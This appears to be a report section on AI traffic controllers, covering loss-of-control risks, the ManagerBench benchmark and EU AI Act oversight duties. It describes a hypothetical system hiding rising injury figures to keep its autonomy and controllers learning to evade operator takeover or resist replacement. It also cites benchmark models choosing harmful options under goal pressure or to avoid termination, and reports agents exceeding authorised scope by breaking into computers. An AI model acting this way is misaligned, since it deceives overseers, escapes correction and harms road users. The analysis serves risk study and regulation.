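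The MILTON study's entries on loss of control include cases where the controllers don't receive MILTON's plans, its reasons or the future actions it has simulated. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might hide rising crash, injury or emissions figures to avoid losing some of its functions or autonomy. For instance, if serious injuries rose from 200 to 230 a year after a change in signal timing, it could report 200 and keep the new timings.

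The broken-links method assumes that information goes missing and does not distinguish between MILTON concealing its plans and a programmer forgetting to put them on the screen. These entries are therefore not evidence that a system would conceal its plans. The study gives good reasons to protect this information, but any argument that a system would conceal it deliberately has to rest on the four premises.

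Today's learned controllers have goals only in a weak sense. After training, a signal controller is a formula that turns queue lengths and waiting times into a choice of phase, and it need not contain anything like an intention. Whatever was going on inside it, the simulated controller that blocked a ramp was still very effective at raising average speeds, but its "goal" covered only one stretch of road.

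A controller with a short planning horizon has little reason to resist correction. For example, a controller might choose a signal phase every ten seconds and give each step's reward 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's. If staff are going to replace it in ten minutes, the traffic at that point has 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, of the weight of the traffic now, so it would gain almost nothing by preventing the replacement. A system that planned tolls and routes over months would need to give the future much more weight, and being replaced could then greatly reduce its expected reward. Designers could reward it for its supervisors' approval, but it could also earn approval by hiding bad news.

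The claim that the system understands its situation is the weakest of the four for existing signal controllers, because their inputs describe vehicles and lights, not operators, contracts or off switches. But a controller can sometimes learn to avoid correction by trial and error, without knowing that operators exist. Suppose staff take over whenever a camera shows more than 40 cars in a queue, and the controller scores worse each time they do. If it keeps learning on the street, it may learn to hold cars where the camera can't see them. Simulators rarely include operators who step in, so a controller trained in one would usually have no opportunity to learn this.

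A signal controller can choose among a few phases. Safety interlocks block conflicting greens, staff can disconnect it, and police and hospitals count injuries separately. MILTON would have far more options. McLean and colleagues imagine it turning the public against human drivers through apps and social media, lobbying governments, getting insurers to raise premiums, or making the roads worse for vehicles it doesn't control. Most of these depend on other people or on access that designers needn't grant. Insurers have their own claims data, and traffic software doesn't need access to social media. But MILTON could make the roads worse using only the traffic lights. The interlocks would allow an extra 20 seconds of red on streets used mainly by human drivers.

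The argument depends on all four premises. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 1 in 16. But they are not independent, because a system that can plan months ahead is also more likely to understand its operators, and cities are more likely to give it wide powers. The argument is therefore weak for today's signal controllers and much stronger for a system like MILTON.

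### What ManagerBench tested

Language models are closer to MILTON than signal controllers are, because they learn from text that discusses managers, regulators and shutdowns. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models choose harmful options to meet operational goals. Its scenarios were written with the help of three language models and cover 11 fields, including transport. Each scenario gives the model a goal, a measure of success and a choice between an option that meets the goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse.

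An invented example for transport would be a choice between a delivery schedule that meets its target but causes minor injuries to 5 per cent of the drivers and a slower one that injures nobody. To put pressure on the model, the scenarios also present the harm as statistically small, hard to trace and already accepted by competitors. They also give the model an incentive of its own, such as avoiding termination or gaining a backup on a safer computer.

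A model could do well on these 1,428 scenarios simply by rejecting anything that sounds harmful. The researchers therefore added 1,012 in which the only damage is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and the sensible choice is to meet the goal. They combined the two results in one score:

score = 2 × H × P / (H + P)

where H is the percentage of choices that avoid harming people, and P the percentage that meet the goal when only objects suffer. The table gives results for five of the models. For the last column, the researchers added the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters".

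| Model | Avoids harming people (H) | Meets the goal when only objects suffer (P) | Combined score | H with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 | 9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59 | 76% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 | 90% |

Tossing a coin would get a combined score of 50, so even the best model did only moderately better than chance. The score weights both kinds of error equally, but a city would surely prefer a manager that is too protective of traffic cones to one that injures people.

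When asked to compare the two options, the models generally rated the harmful one as worse, much as human volunteers did. All the models became more cautious as the number of people harmed increased, but several were also more willing to cause harm when the benefit was larger.

The effect of the added instruction is the most worrying result for a transport department. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from avoiding harm in just over half of the scenarios to almost never avoiding it. An official under pressure to cut delay could easily write a similar instruction without intending anyone to get hurt.

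These results are weak evidence about whether a model would resist correction. The scenarios combined several kinds of pressure, and Simhi and colleagues didn't test each separately, so the threat of termination may have made no difference. The models also had to choose between two written options, whereas a good system in a control room could often ask a supervisor instead. Scores didn't vary systematically across the 11 fields, so there is no sign that transport differs from the others. The tests took place in August and September 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

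Outside the laboratory exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Those agents could run programs and reach other machines over a network, which a conventional signal controller can't do. The incidents are much more relevant to a city that gives a language-model agent access to its traffic network, since they show that an agent may not stay within its written limits.

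### When the EU treats traffic software as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sets duties according to the risk a system poses. AI for managing road traffic counts as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a "safety component", which broadly means a part that protects people or property, or whose failure endangers them. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

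The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help suppliers decide whether their systems are high-risk. In its road traffic examples, the Commission distinguishes mainly between software that takes action and software that provides information.

| What the AI does | Safety component in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
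| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Gives some road users priority and exchanges data with them | Yes | A fault could cause collisions or gridlock, or block ambulances |
| Detects heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse |
| Analyses traffic without triggering any changes | No | Traffic can run without it |
| Predicts when infrastructure needs maintenance | No | It is one precaution among several |

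By this reasoning, an adaptive signal controller that uses AI is high-risk, while a tool like Google's Green Light, whose suggestions engineers can reject, probably isn't. The distinction is sensible in principle but may matter little in practice, because engineers might approve every suggestion without checking it. The advisory tool would then control the lights almost as directly as the automatic one.

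The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the first part of that conclusion less certain, because it amends the Act to narrow what counts as a safety component. According to a recital (an introductory passage that guides how courts read a law), a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation have no such function.

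The supplier of a learned signal controller could argue that its product only reduces delay, because the interlock in the cabinet keeps conflicting traffic apart. In its draft, the Commission similarly reasons that software that forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid has no direct safety function, because other systems handle safety. A city with excellent interlocks could therefore find it harder to show that its AI is high-risk.

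However, Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a system aimed only at efficiency may still be a safety component if a malfunction could create a hazard. For example, a faulty controller could trap an ambulance in gridlock even with an interlock in place. But the Commission published this draft before the Omnibus became law, and the final guidelines may differ.

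### What high-risk status requires

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For a city buying traffic software, these would normally be the supplier and the traffic authority. According to Conti and colleagues, who list the duties by article, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, document the system's accuracy and test how well it withstands errors and attacks. The provider must also check that the system complies with the Act before selling it, register it, monitor it in use and report serious incidents.

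Article 14 covers human oversight and closely matches the three abilities described at the start. People must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output without relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The article requires a stop button and suitable information, but a city still has to hire enough people to use them. An operator who gets 174 alarms a shift could have every tool the law requires and still miss a junction that needs attention.

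The duty to keep automatic logs could be unusually useful on roads. A log of every signal change and every press of the crossing button would give investigators a good estimate of how long an injured pedestrian had been waiting, which police reports seldom record.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as road traffic, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. For AI built into regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028. The 16-month delay gives cities time to prepare, but traffic systems introduced in the meantime will run without these particular protections.

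Before using a high-risk system, some public bodies must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Conti and colleagues include this duty in their list for transport, but Article 27 of the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts critical infrastructure, the category that includes road traffic. Such an assessment would be a natural place to check whether poorer districts get longer waits or whether the system tracks where people go. Data protection law still applies to the tracking, but a city would have to check for unequal waits on its own initiative.

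Research prototypes are a long way from meeting these standards. Conti and colleagues scored 35 papers on language models in transport from 1 (no mention of a requirement) to 5 (fully built in). The papers averaged 3.0 for measuring accuracy, 1.6 for resistance to errors and attacks, and 1.1 for testing under realistic conditions. Academic papers don't have to meet the legal standards for commercial products, so these scores don't measure the quality of the systems cities are buying. But they suggest that a supplier starting from this research would have to do a lot more work to meet the standards.

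### Recommendations for transport authorities

Elsewhere, authorities have mostly had to rely on advice. Transport ministers of the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation, adopted the *Policy Recommendation Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Transport Authorities* in Leipzig in May 2025. They recommend that authorities put someone in charge of overseeing AI, keep an inventory of the systems in use, assess the risks of each one, and train or recruit people with the necessary skills.

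An inventory can reveal problems that a review of any single system would miss. A city might discover, for example, that its signals, bus priority and toll software all rely on the same data supplier, so that one fault could disrupt all three. The ministers also want risk assessments to examine how employees use a system's output, to make sure that they don't rely on it too much. A traffic centre could check how often its operators reject a suggestion. If they accept 1,000 in a row, the software may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking. Including a few deliberately bad suggestions in a drill would show which explanation is right.

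The recommendation covers more systems than the AI Act's high-risk rules do, because it applies to every AI system an authority uses, not only safety components. It is much weaker in other respects, since it sets no minimum number of staff, no limit on how long people may wait at a crossing and no penalty for doing nothing.

American and British authorities can also draw on advice about complex traffic systems. In 2012, the US Department of Transportation advised evaluating an adaptive system in detail before installing it. That advice is still sound, though it predates current learned controllers. The consultancy TRL's guide for the UK Department for Transport introduces methods such as STPA. Following both documents will help an authority ask suppliers better questions, but neither is binding.

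### Harms the rules leave out

The AI Act's high-risk rules for road traffic focus on safety, so they cover only part of the harm an AI traffic manager can do. An app that fills one route while another is empty wastes thousands of hours but is hard to describe as a safety component. The same is true of toll software that raises revenue by congesting the free lanes.

Extra traffic is even harder to bring under these rules. More driving means more exhaust fumes and probably more crashes, but the resulting harm to people's health comes from thousands of separate decisions to drive. The Commission takes a narrow view of such indirect harm in its draft. For example, it doesn't class an electricity forecast as high-risk, even though the forecast could mislead the market and affect the stability of the grid, because there is no direct link between the system and the potential harm. A controller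 that shortened journeys and so attracted more cars would have an even less direct link to anyone's illness.

A city controls cost mostly through purchasing, because a supplier could comply with every article of the Act and still raise its fees sharply once the city depended on it.

A city can fill many of these gaps through its contract with the supplier. It could require monthly figures for the longest wait on each approach, pedestrian delay and travel times on the side streets, and make part of the fee depend on them. It could also require a yearly test of the fallback plan on an ordinary weekday, without the supplier's staff present. Total driving across the region is a poor basis for a fee, because fuel prices and new jobs affect it far more than traffic lights do. The city would have to measure it separately and decide what to do if it rises.
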